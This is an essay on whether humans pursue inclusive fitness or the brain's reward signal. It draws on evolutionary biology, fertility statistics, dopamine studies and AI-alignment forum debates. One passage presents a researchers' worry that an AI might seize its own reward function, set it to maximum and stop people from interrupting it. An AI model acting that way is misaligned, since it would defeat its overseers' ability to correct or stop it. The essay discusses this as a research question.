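# Do humans maximise reward or reproduction? Wireheading and what the human case says about trained AI

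## Reproduction, reward and wireheading: the question and its terms

Natural selection shaped humans by favouring genes that helped their carriers leave descendants. But the brain guides a person's day-to-day behaviour, and it learns in large part from signals that food, sex and company set off. Biologists, neuroscientists and, more recently, AI researchers have had reason to ask whether people pursue reproduction, those signals, or neither. Much of the evidence concerns wireheading, in which a person or animal triggers the brain's reward signal directly, for example through an electrode.

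A woman goes out for pizza with her friends after work. She might want descendants, since people who eat well and have allies are better placed to raise children. She might want the reward signal, which is the brain activity that the taste triggers and that makes her more likely to come back next week. She might want the pleasure, which is how the eating and talking feel to her. Or she might want the pizza and the friends themselves. On an ordinary evening she gets the meal, the company, the pleasure and the signal together, and perhaps a slight reproductive advantage, so her behaviour doesn't show which of them she came for.

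The reward signal and pleasure are the easiest of these to confuse. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention*, a review of the brain circuits involved, splits what scientists loosely call "reward" into pleasure, learning and motivation, which are connected but separable. The reward signal belongs with learning. It is whatever quantity the brain uses to strengthen or weaken the behaviour it has just produced. Pleasure is an experience that often occurs with the signal, but an animal can be driven to get something it does not enjoy.

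### What selection favours

A count of children is too crude a measure of reproductive success, because a person also shares genes with relatives. To account for this, the biologist W. D. Hamilton defined inclusive genetic fitness in 1964 as, roughly, how far an organism spreads copies of its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives. "Reproduction" is a short name for it. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) describes it as the sum of the effects that an organism's behaviour has on reproductive success, its own or others', with each effect multiplied by the organism's relatedness to the individual affected. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* gives relatedness as 1 to oneself and 0 to a random member of the population. Between full siblings it is one half on average.

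The same weighting appears in Hamilton's rule, which gives the condition for selection to make a trait more common:

*rb* − *c* > 0

Here *c* is the number of offspring the individual with the trait loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Suppose a woman gives up one child of her own to help her sister, who can then raise three more. Since *r* is ½ for full sisters, *rb* − *c* is ½ × 3 − 1 = ½, so selection favours this kind of help even though the helper has fewer children. Her inclusive fitness counts only the nieces who exist because of her help, not those who would have grown up anyway, and Hamilton also subtracted any children she has because of other people's help.

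Birch points out that the sum makes sense only if the effects of different individuals on one another's reproduction simply add up. He thinks real populations are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, though they come close when selection is weak in a particular way. This matters to a theorist of social insects, but it matters much less for whether people maximise reproduction, because the gaps between what people do and what would spread their genes are large.

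Selection "rewards" inclusive fitness only in a figurative sense. When an aunt helps her nieces survive, she receives nothing in return and her brain need not change. Instead, the genes that inclined her to help become slightly more common in the next generation.

### What learning strengthens

Within-lifetime learning, by contrast, changes a single brain over its owner's life. Computer scientists call the relevant kind reinforcement learning. The learner acts, receives a reward, which in a machine is just a number, and adjusts so that actions that brought more reward become more likely in similar situations. Over many rounds this produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Under the woman's policy, she goes into the pizza shop when she sees it at seven in the evening.

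The word "reward" is ambiguous. In everyday English it means the thing received, such as a pizza, and some neuroscientists use it that way too. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) defines a reward as anything for which an animal will work. The reward signal, by contrast, is a quantity inside the learner. In the brain, an important part of this signal appears to track how much better an outcome is than expected, rather than how good it is.

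Built-in rewards are things that set off the signal without any learning. Rolls calls them primary reinforcers and estimates that there may be on the order of 100, each specified by different genes. His examples include the taste of food to a hungry animal, a pleasant touch and, on the negative side, pain. Learned values are wants that experience has attached to things in the world. The sight of food comes to matter because the taste follows it, and the sight of a particular person comes to matter because of what that person's company has brought.

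The line between built-in rewards and learned values is less clear than the definitions suggest. A 2021 conference poster, *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, lists food, sex and some social interactions as built-in rewards, and ice cream, books, sports and specific friendships as things people must learn to value. Rolls, however, uses the taste of ice cream as an example of a primary reinforcer. Both can be right, since a child responds to sweetness and fat without being taught, but has to learn that the ice cream van sells them. Likewise, the woman's evening includes built-in rewards, such as taste when hungry and some kinds of human contact, as well as a learned fondness for this pizza shop and these three friends.

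Selection and learning therefore favour different things, although selection built the machinery people learn with. An animal cannot perceive its own inclusive fitness, so its brain cannot use it as a reward signal. Its reward circuits respond instead to things it can perceive, such as sweetness or a caress, that were correlated with reproduction among its ancestors.

### What "maximise" has to mean

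Scientists disagree about whether organisms maximise reward, partly because they use "maximise" in different senses. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, starts from the premise that individual survival and evolutionary selection require organisms to maximise reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, holds nearly the opposite view of systems that learn from reward. The example of the woman eating pizza with friends is adapted from his essay.

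"Maximise" can describe the process that shaped an agent or the choices the agent now makes. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, draws a similar distinction between success metrics, which score an agent, and target states, which the agent tries to bring about. A shepherd who trains a dog with biscuits may end up with a dog that herds to get biscuits or, after the same training, one that herds sheep whether or not anyone has biscuits.

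Turner uses evolution to argue that "a process selected agents for X" does not by itself imply "the agents pursue X". Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that try to maximise it. To show why the inference fails, he imagines an agent that receives reward in training if and only if it reaches a certain goal, which is also the only red object around. Selecting for getting reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so we cannot tell from the training record which of these the agent has come to pursue.

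When two things usually occur together, we can learn which one an agent is pursuing by seeing which it chooses when it can have only one. Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" includes this test. Such an agent gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would choose the reward signal without a pizza over a pizza that produced no signal.

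The definition concerns only an agent's choices, and Turner says explicitly that an agent can qualify without containing any representation of reward. The definition also requires reliability, so someone who once prefers a sugary drink to a nourishing soup does not count as a reward optimiser.

The same test applies to reproduction, because contraception lets people have sex without having children, and donor sperm and in vitro fertilisation let them have children without sex. A reproduction optimiser would reliably choose the children, even if they brought no joy and someone else raised them. Because inclusive fitness counts relatives, a childless person who devotes herself to her sister's family might still pass in principle. The test also requires a real choice. People who lived before reliable contraception had large families, but they seldom had the chance to choose between sex and children,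 so their fertility is weak evidence of their aims.

A person can fail the test and still care about reproduction, for example by wanting children very much but stopping at two. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "hopefully uncontroversial" that people do not maximise inclusive genetic fitness, but grants that many people care a great deal about having children.

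For reward, the closest everyday version of the test is a choice between pleasure without pizza and pizza without pleasure. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure unless they were really hungry and needed the calories, and he concludes that people are usually at least weakly motivated by experience. This is a notable concession, since his essay argues against reward as a target, but it should not carry much weight because it is a guess about an imagined choice. Pizza also makes the choice easy, since hardly anyone cares what happens to a pizza for its own sake. People might well answer differently if they were offered the pleasure of seeing their friends without actually seeing them.

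The guess is also about pleasure. In the same footnote, Turner says he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signal and does not think they are the same. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* notes that people do not perceive reward itself, so nobody can ask a diner the strict version of the question in words. To find out what someone would do for the signal alone, an experimenter has to produce it by other means.

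### Wireheading, strict and loose

AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, defines wireheading as stimulating an agent's reward mechanism directly, instead of through achieving the agent's goals in the world. It likens this to reaching into the agent's head and turning up a counter that registers how satisfied the agent is. The name comes from experiments in which rats could press a button to send current through electrodes in their own brains.

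An electrode is the clearest case of wireheading because it bypasses the senses. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, uses the word for any faking of reward signals, including both electrical stimulation and drugs that mimic the brain's natural pleasure signals. This is a modest extension, since such drugs also act directly on the brain's reward machinery rather than through anything it evolved to detect.

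Popular usage stretches "wireheading" to cover junk food, pornography or slot machines. A doughnut triggers the reward signal through the tongue by being sweet and fatty, which is what the signal normally responds to, and the person who wants a doughnut gets a real one. If it seems like a cheat, that is because we are judging it by what helped her ancestors reproduce instead of by what her reward signal responds to. Sex with contraception would also be a cheat by the ancestral standard. From here on, "wireheading" means direct action on the reward signal, and any looser uses are labelled.

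Wireheading in the strict sense separates the reward signal from nearly everything else, including pizza, friends and reproduction. Tomasik observes that it is maladaptive, since an addict more interested in the next hit than in food or sex is less likely to pass on genes. Given an electrode that worked well enough, a person who maximised either reward or reproduction would do very badly at the other. The electrode separates the signal from pleasure less cleanly, because the same current may produce both.

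### Why AI researchers took up the question

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. In a standard textbook definition that Turner quotes, the learner's task is to learn to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Read literally, this suggests that a capable enough system would eventually pursue the number itself. AISafety.info describes the worry that an AI might gain access to its own reward function and set the reward to its maximum. This could be harmless if the system then stopped doing anything, but dangerous if a powerful system also took steps to prevent anyone from interrupting it.

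People are the obvious precedent for AI trained on reward, because they are intelligent agents whose brains learn from reward. If they mostly do not pursue the reward signal, then training on reward does not guarantee an agent that seeks it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes similarly argues that an agent that learns from reward and plans ahead is generally trying to do something, but generally something other than maximise the reward signal.

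The evidence from humans is mixed. Turner himself says the strongest evidence he knows for agents valuing reward for its own sake is that some people value it strongly and many seem to value it weakly. In 2023 he added a note limiting his essay to one family of training methods, in which the system adjusts its policy directly from reward without learning a model of its surroundings. The pseudonymous writer gwern, whose objection prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. If the human brain turned out to run one of these algorithms, the human case would become a reason to expect AI systems that seek reward.

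## Why people do not maximise reproduction

Whether people aim at reproduction is easier to test than whether they aim at the reward signal, because contraception and fertility clinics already give people the relevant choices. Most people who have these options don't choose as someone trying to maximise reproduction would. Evolutionary psychologists had an explanation for this well before AI researchers took an interest.

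### Executing adaptations

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argued that individual organisms are better described as "adaptation-executers" than as "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a feature that evolved because it helped its carriers reproduce, such as an eye or a fondness for infants. An organism executes an adaptation when it does what the adaptation inclines it to do, whether or not this still helps it reproduce.

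Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who sees people as fitness-maximisers will ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it suited the body's need for salt and the availability of salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages in which much of human evolution took place. Their question has an answer even if Susan is eating more salt than is good for her.

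Such a mechanism arises over many generations. Suppose a mutation changes how a woman's brain develops, so that she finds infants slightly more appealing. Where infants die without constant attention, her children survive slightly more often than her neighbours' do, and some of them carry the mutation. Eventually nearly everyone has it, though no one's brain ever registered that fitness had gone up. Her descendants inherit only the fondness for infants, which an adopted baby triggers just as well.

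In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares an adaptation to a Phillips screwdriver, which does not change shape to fit a flat-head screw. His main example is the taste for sugar and fat, which led people to scarce calories fifty thousand years ago and now leads them to ice cream.

One difficulty with selection building a brain that wants fitness is that the brain would need some way to detect it. By Hamilton's rule, helping a relative spreads the helper's genes only if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the number of extra children the relative raises, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Suppose a man could raise one more child of his own (*c* = 1) or put the same effort into helping a first cousin (*r* = ⅛). Helping would spread more of his genes only if the cousin raised more than eight additional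 children because of it. The man would have to know how closely they are related and how many children the cousin would have had anyway, and he can't perceive either number. He also couldn't learn by trial and error, because the results would arrive decades after the choice, mixed up with the results of everything else he had done.

A second difficulty is that nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until 1964. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, commenting on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, argued that selection therefore had no opportunity to favour brains that came to value it. Another commenter, James Payor, objected that ancestral people surely had ideas such as the number of their descendants or the power of their family, and said that he values some of these himself. Pope agreed that they had related concepts, and added that people today are more likely to care about those than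 about, say, donating as much sperm as possible.

Tooby and Cosmides go further and argue that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. This seems too strong if it covers goals that people adopt by reasoning. Someone who has read Hamilton's work on inclusive fitness could decide to maximise her own and work out which choices would do so. The claim is more plausible if it covers only the goals that genes can build into a brain before a person learns about evolution.

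Executing adaptations and maximising fitness could be two levels of description of the same behaviour. A chess program only executes instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it is trying to win, because it finds strong moves in positions that nobody has seen before. For it to make sense to say that people maximise fitness, they would have to find ways to have more descendants in circumstances that their ancestors never faced, and modern life has supplied several of these.

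### What people do with the choice

Contraception is the most familiar evidence that people do not maximise reproduction. The United Nations estimated that about 874 million women of reproductive age were using a modern method in 2021. Contraceptive use doesn't prove much by itself, since a couple who want eight healthy children might still use it to space them out. The total number of children people have is better evidence.

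The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if current birth rates at each age continued. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. South Korea's official rate rose from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.80 in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). It was 0.87 in August 2026, after 26 consecutive months of increase (The Korea Times, *Births up 13% in August to highest in 7 years*, 2026). In England and Wales, the official rate fell to a record low of 1.39 in 2025 (Nation.Cymru, *Welsh fertility rates remain well below population replacement level*, 2026).

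The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think its figure of 2.23 for 2026 is too high. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports their estimate of at most 2.19, just under the 2.20 they calculate the world's population now needs to replace itself. They acknowledge that the difference is within measurement error. Their paper also shows that low fertility has spread well beyond rich countries, with 2025 rates of 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia.

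These rates measure births in a single period, so they dip when women postpone having children. Whether a population replaces itself also doesn't show what motivates its members. Fitness-maximisers could decline in number during a famine, and a population could double every generation without anyone trying to have descendants. A better standard is the number of children that people could have raised. A couple in Cardiff with two children could almost certainly have raised four or five, with better odds of survival than most of their ancestors could offer.

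Raising more children takes money and sleep and can hold back a career, and some people have fewer children than they want because they can't find a partner or can't conceive. Singapore has tried to reduce the financial cost. It committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 budget year, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, after its fertility rate fell from 0.97 in 2024 to 0.87 in 2025. The new money may yet have some effect. Still, a parent who chooses a larger flat over a third child is doing something a reproduction optimiser would do only if the flat led to more descendants.

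Sperm and egg donors can have genetic children without most of the work and expense of raising them, so donation is a cleaner test of whether people try to maximise reproduction. People have never queued outside sperm banks as they do outside shops for a new video game. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that people responded to the chance to donate "with a yawn", in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...*, from *If Anyone Builds It*.

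The queues are short for other reasons too. Clinics screen donors, and many countries limit how often clinics can use each donor. Britain allows a donor to help at most ten families. But most men never enquire about donating, even though helping ten families would give a man far more children than the average father has.

Egg donation is harder, since it requires hormone injections and a medical procedure. In the comments on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Ben Pace estimated that many women could still have 50 to 100 children if they found others to carry their eggs, and a few could have tens of thousands. He would expect fitness-maximisers to have built a market around this. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that any woman who tried it would face public condemnation and perhaps legal trouble, and that her children might be shunned. That may be true of a woman who hires fifty surrogates, but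 it explains less well why so few people make a single donation, which hardly anyone would hear about.

Yudkowsky and Soares also report informal polls. In one, a "shady superbeing" offers, for a dollar, to put one of your chromosomes in each of a million children born next year, with the parents' agreement. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 51.1 per cent accepted. Acceptance fell to 30 per cent at a price of $10,000. A child ordinarily inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the offer is genetically equivalent to having about 43,000 children. Yudkowsky and Soares give the figure as 21,739 because they divide a million by all 46 chromosomes in a human cell. In a similar poll, 57 per cent said yes to having a thousand children they would never know.

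The respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers, and he and Soares advise against taking the results too seriously. Some people may have refused because they distrusted the superbeing, while others may have accepted because they thought their genes would benefit the next generation. Even so, nearly half turned down tens of thousands of descendants to save a dollar, which a reproduction optimiser presumably would not do. The acceptances suggest that many people feel some desire for descendants they will never meet, at least when it costs nothing.

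A few people go much further. In 2023 a court in The Hague barred a Dutch sperm donor who had fathered at least 550 children from donating to more prospective parents. His behaviour is much closer to what a reproduction optimiser would do, but it doesn't show his motive, since a man might donate this often for attention, for money or to help others. Cases like his are also rare enough to make the news. If people in general maximised reproduction, courts and clinics would often have to stop men from donating this much.

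### Small families as a long-term strategy

Perhaps people who have only two children are maximising reproduction over several generations. Children from small families get more of their parents' money and attention, so they might do better in life and have more children themselves. Tekofsky makes a version of this argument, saying that people trade quantity of offspring for quality, for example by waiting for a better partner.

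Having fewer children leaves a man with more descendants only if the gain in later generations outweighs the loss in the first. A man with two children, for example, has as many grandchildren as a man with four only if his children have twice as many each, on average. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested whether this happens in *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness among New Mexican Men?* (1995), using interviews with a representative sample of 7,107 men living in Albuquerque between 1990 and 1993. Men with more children had more grandchildren, and there was no moderate number of children that produced the most. Children from larger families did get less education and earn less, but this did not reduce their own fertility enough to offset their greater number.

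Any reproductive benefit of having few children might appear only after the grandchildren's generation. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) looked further in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*. They used Swedish records to follow four generations, starting with about 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. People who had few children had more successful descendants, in measures such as education and income, and this advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. Despite this advantage, people who had few children left fewer descendants.

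Neither study was an experiment. People who stopped at two children may have had reasons the researchers couldn't see, such as poor health, and might have done worse with five than the people who chose to have five. Four generations of data are also too few to rule out a benefit that appears in the tenth, perhaps because wealthy lines are more likely to survive a future catastrophe. Tekofsky mentions a handful of Dutch families who have been rich since the seventeenth century. Her example shows that fortunes can last, but not that the founders of these families have more living descendants than their poorer neighbours do.

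Tekofsky also replies that parents may overestimate how much quality helps, which would make them poor maximisers rather than people with some other aim. In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger suggests a way to tell the difference. Suppose the best way to have many descendants turned out to be having lots of poor children with few options. A mistaken maximiser who learned this would be strongly tempted to do it, but most parents would be appalled, because they want their children to have good lives. This seems right, and it applies to the Swedish result too, since parents who read it are unlikely to feel that they have been making a mistake.

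### Soares, Cannell and Sotala

AI researchers have argued about this because they use evolution as a precedent for training AI. They disagree about what evolution did to people and, separately, about whether it is the right precedent.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does the same job for your genes better, by cold calculation. If losing your taste for art would put off potential mates, the offer includes enough extra attractiveness to compensate. Soares would refuse, and he expects his readers would too, without first working out how the offer would affect their number of grandchildren. He also doubts that loving parents care whether their children have genomes, and asks whether they would feel that nearly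 everything of value had been lost if their children somehow moved from biology to silicon.

These thought experiments have the usual problems, but they address the right question, which is whether anyone would be satisfied if the effect on their fitness were held fixed or made favourable.

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), thinks it doesn't matter that people reproduce because they like sex and babies rather than because they calculate fitness. "Alignment" here means getting a trained system to serve the objective it was trained for. If evolution's objective is to produce copies of genes, Cannell argues, humans are one of its greatest successes. He sets the expected score of a typical great ape species at 1 and puts the human score above 10,000. He would also expect to find the ruins of civilisations built by earlier species that stopped reproducing,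 if intelligence tended to make species lose interest in it.

There are many humans, but their number probably does not measure what selection favours. A commenter, TekhneMakre, replied with an example of two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Gene A spreads until every member has it, even if the species shrinks as a result, and gene B disappears. Selection within a species therefore favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether the total number of copies rises or falls.

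Someone else in the discussion objected that, by this measure, a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would count as a success if all ten carried it, although most people would call that an evolutionary failure. But selection has no foresight, and nothing in the process prevents such a gene from spreading. Cannell pointed out that competition between groups and between species gives some protection against such genes. TekhneMakre thought this competition was far weaker than the competition between genes within a species.

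Even if Cannell is right about how to measure success, his argument would show only that evolution produced many humans, which Soares doesn't deny. It wouldn't show what any of those humans wanted, just as a large harvest doesn't show that wheat wants to feed people.

Cannell says that some people plainly do try to maximise something like inclusive fitness, citing the command to "be fruitful and multiply" and the old nobility's talk of bloodlines. These examples show that people care about descendants, but they are weaker evidence that people try to maximise inclusive fitness. A duke who disinherits an illegitimate son is protecting a title, even though the son carries as many of his genes as the heir does. Tekofsky, who considers herself fairly close to a fitness optimiser, says that she identifies with a family "strain" passed down the generations but doesn't count her mediocre eyesight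 as part of it, though an inclusive fitness maximiser would have no reason to exclude the genes for it.

Kaj Sotala objects to the claim that evolution optimised humans for fitness. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023), he argues that selection acts on particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. He gives the example of a breeder who selects moths for light colour. Among 100 moths, she picks all 36 with two copies of a "light" gene variant, 36 of the 48 with one copy, and 8 of the 16 with none. If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark variant from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45 and 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. It would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, because she was selecting for light colour and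 the two fitnesses only measure how strongly she favoured one variant over the other.

This reading of fitness has precedents in the philosophy of biology. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that all four can be understood as measures of how intense selection is.

A commenter called leogao accepted the example of the breeder but not its extension to nature. The breeder decides on a colour first, and fitness follows from her decision. In the wild, fitness comes first and determines which colour spreads. Soot from factories darkened the trees of industrial England, birds ate the moths that stood out against them, and dark moths became common because they survived to reproduce. When the air cleared, light moths returned for the same reason. Survival and reproduction are therefore a better candidate for what selection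 is "for" than any particular colour, and leogao seems to be right on this point.

This disagreement hardly matters for the question of human motives. If selection never optimised for fitness, there is even less reason to expect people to pursue it. Sotala says that evolution gave people many desires, including for sex, for having children and for looking after them, and that people weigh these differently depending on their circumstances. This is close to Tooby and Cosmides's view. Sotala also agreed with leogao's more modest version of the argument, that people still have their old drives but these no longer have the same effect on fitness.

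People limited their families long before modern contraception. Sotala therefore corrects the popular story in which evolution made people want sex, sex led to babies, and contraception then broke the link. He cites research on the Ache, foragers in Paraguay who killed about a fifth of their children, and on the Ayoreo of Bolivia, among whom 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide during one period of fieldwork. Foragers, for whom small children are a burden, tend to have fewer children than farmers, who can put them to work. Infants also die without years of care, so a desire for sex alone could not have kept a lineage going. And people still want children for their own sake. In a 2022 poll he cites, only 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

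This amends the argument, because it means that people who use contraception have not abandoned what selection gave them. But wanting children differs from wanting as many copies of one's genes as possible, and nearly all of the 78 per cent will have far fewer children than they could. The forager families may have been about the right size for reproduction in their conditions, since a mother who has to carry two infants on the move might lose both. The evidence from Albuquerque and Uppsala suggests that this is not true of small families today.

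### Selection on the wish for children

Tekofsky argues in her comments that if some people want children more than others do, and this difference is partly heritable, selection should now be acting on it. When sex reliably led to babies, a strong sex drive was enough to produce a large family. With contraception, the people who leave the most descendants are increasingly those who want children for their own sake, and she expects later generations to inherit that wish.

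A calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose that 5 per cent of people have a disposition that leads to three children per couple, and that everyone else has one and a half children per couple. Suppose also that people marry only within their own group and that children always inherit their parents' disposition. The first group then doubles relative to the second in each generation, and after five generations, or around 150 years, it makes up 63 per cent of the population. In reality, children inherit such dispositions much less reliably, so the change would be much slower. Children of large families often decide to have small ones, and many of the differences in family size between communities come from religion and custom, which can change within a lifetime.

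Tekofsky argues that selection should eventually favour people who pursue fitness directly, and so calls people fitness-maximisers who are still catching up with a new environment. But future selection can't change what people want now. Another commenter, tailcalled, agrees with the prediction but points out that people who pursue fitness directly are currently a small minority.

It is also unclear whether selection would ever produce a desire for fitness itself. Genes that made people long for babies would spread under present conditions, but that longing would be another adaptation rather than a desire for fitness. Someone who longs for babies wants to hold and raise them, so she might have six of her own and still never think of donating her eggs. If artificial wombs or convincing robot infants became available, her desire could lead her away from reproduction, just as the desire for sex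 does now. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes creatures that care only about inclusive fitness. They would never bother with sex that involved birth control, and their grandmothers would babysit until they became a net drain on the family's resources, then kill themselves.

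## How rewards from food, sex and company train human wants

The woman who went out for pizza had to learn to like that shop and those friends. Neuroscientists can describe fairly exactly how rewards produce this kind of learning, though they still disagree about what the brain signal involved represents.

### Learning from surprise

On the standard account, the brain learns from the difference between what it gets and what it expected. This difference is the reward prediction error: the reward received, plus what the learner now expects, minus what it expected before. In symbols,

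δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward that arrives now, *V*(now) is the future reward the learner expected in its present situation, and *V*(next) is the future reward it expects in the next one. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner adds δ times a learning rate to *V*(now). The learning rate sets how fast it revises its expectations.

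Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 10. Its learning rate is 0.5, γ is 1, and it can't predict when the tone will sound. The tone's value starts at 0, so the first juice is a complete surprise and δ is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. The tone's value rises by half of δ, to 5. On the second trial the monkey expects 5, so δ is 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 and the value rises to 7.5. After the third trial it is 8.75. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the fourth trial, the monkey expects 8.75 and gets nothing, so δ is −8.75.

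| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | Tone's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 (no juice) | 8.75 | −8.75 | 4.375 |

As the monkey learns, the prediction error moves from the juice to the tone. The two errors in each row add up to the juice the monkey got, which is 10 on the first three trials and 0 on the last. If the monkey had expected some juice before the tone sounded, the total would be smaller by that amount. Someone trying to maximise her total prediction error would therefore have a reason to keep her expectations low. Some people do try not to get their hopes up, but people don't generally try to forget a good restaurant so that it will surprise them again.

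Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the formula with recordings from individual neurons in monkeys. These neurons are in the midbrain and release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in areas involved in motivation and action. A monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its usual rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

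Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed these responses. They reacted similarly to a morsel of apple and to juice, but did not fire in a burst when the monkey got a puff of air on the hand or salty water in the mouth. The signal therefore seems to carry how much better things are than expected, but not what the good thing was. A monkey that wants apple in particular must get that information from elsewhere in its brain.

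The recordings show that dopamine follows the formula, but not that it causes learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013), using an effect called blocking. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts sugar water learns little about a light that comes on with the tone, because it already expects the sugar. The researchers altered rats' dopamine neurons to fire in response to a laser, then switched the neurons on for a second whenever the expected sugar arrived. If a burst of dopamine acts as a prediction error, these rats should learn about the light.

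The day after training ended, when the light came on by itself, these rats spent more time at the sugar port than rats that had received the laser at other times or lacked the alteration. The difference was clear the first time the light appeared, but over all three presentations it was only a trend. In another experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with the stimulation. Ordinary rats soon lose interest in an empty port. The stimulated rats visited less than when there had been sugar, but still more than the other rats did, including the next day with the laser off.

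They also paired the stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water, grape or tropical punch, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. So the burst can teach a rat where to go without making the drink itself more attractive. But stimulation can change preferences in other settings. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that, after 20 to 25 repetitions, came to prefer a picture followed by juice plus stimulation over one followed by juice alone.

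### Drugs, volunteers and a rival theory

Researchers can't easily do this to healthy people, but they can give them drugs that alter dopamine's effects. In *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2006) gave volunteers L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, or haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, or a placebo. *Computational psychopharmacology*, a review of drug studies, describes the main task as a choice between two abstract images, one of which paid out 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. The volunteers on L-dopa chose the better image more often than those on haloperidol. Scans showed that they also had stronger prediction errors in the ventral striatum, a region that receives many connections from dopamine neurons. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Dopamine in Schizophrenia*,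 the drugs made a difference when people were trying to win but not when trying to avoid a loss.

This evidence is weaker than its influence suggests. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* notes that each group in the original study had only 13 people, and that the brain signal under L-dopa differed from the signal under haloperidol but not from the signal under placebo. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* repeated the task and found no credible evidence that L-dopa improved learning or changed the error signal. The repeat used 150 mg of L-dopa and 2 mg of haloperidol, while the original used 100 mg and 1 mg, according to *Impulse Control Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease*. The higher dose of haloperidol may have raised dopamine in the striatum, so the repeat does not show that the original result was wrong.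 But the main evidence that dopamine causes learning comes from animal studies.

Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, question whether dopamine signals a prediction error at all. In the standard account, an animal that hears a tone before getting juice learns to predict from the tone what will come next. In their theory, the animal looks back when the juice arrives and learns what came before it, and dopamine conveys a causal association between the events. They ran eight tests to tell the theories apart, and report that the results of all eight, in every animal, contradicted the prediction-error account and agreed with theirs.

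Later work on mice gives the rival account some support. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that how much a mouse learns from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse that gets six rewards in an hour learns about ten times as much from each as a mouse that gets sixty, so both learn about the same amount overall. Standard models, in which learning increases with each pairing of cue and reward, don't predict this.

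Other evidence favours the standard account. Qian and colleagues taught animals that a cue predicts a reward, then weakened the link by giving extra rewards without that cue. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came unannounced than when another cue announced them. This looks hard to explain for a theory in which animals only track how often the original cue came before a reward, because that frequency is the same in both cases. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike. In that case, an announced reward would seem to follow the original cue, so the link would weaken less.

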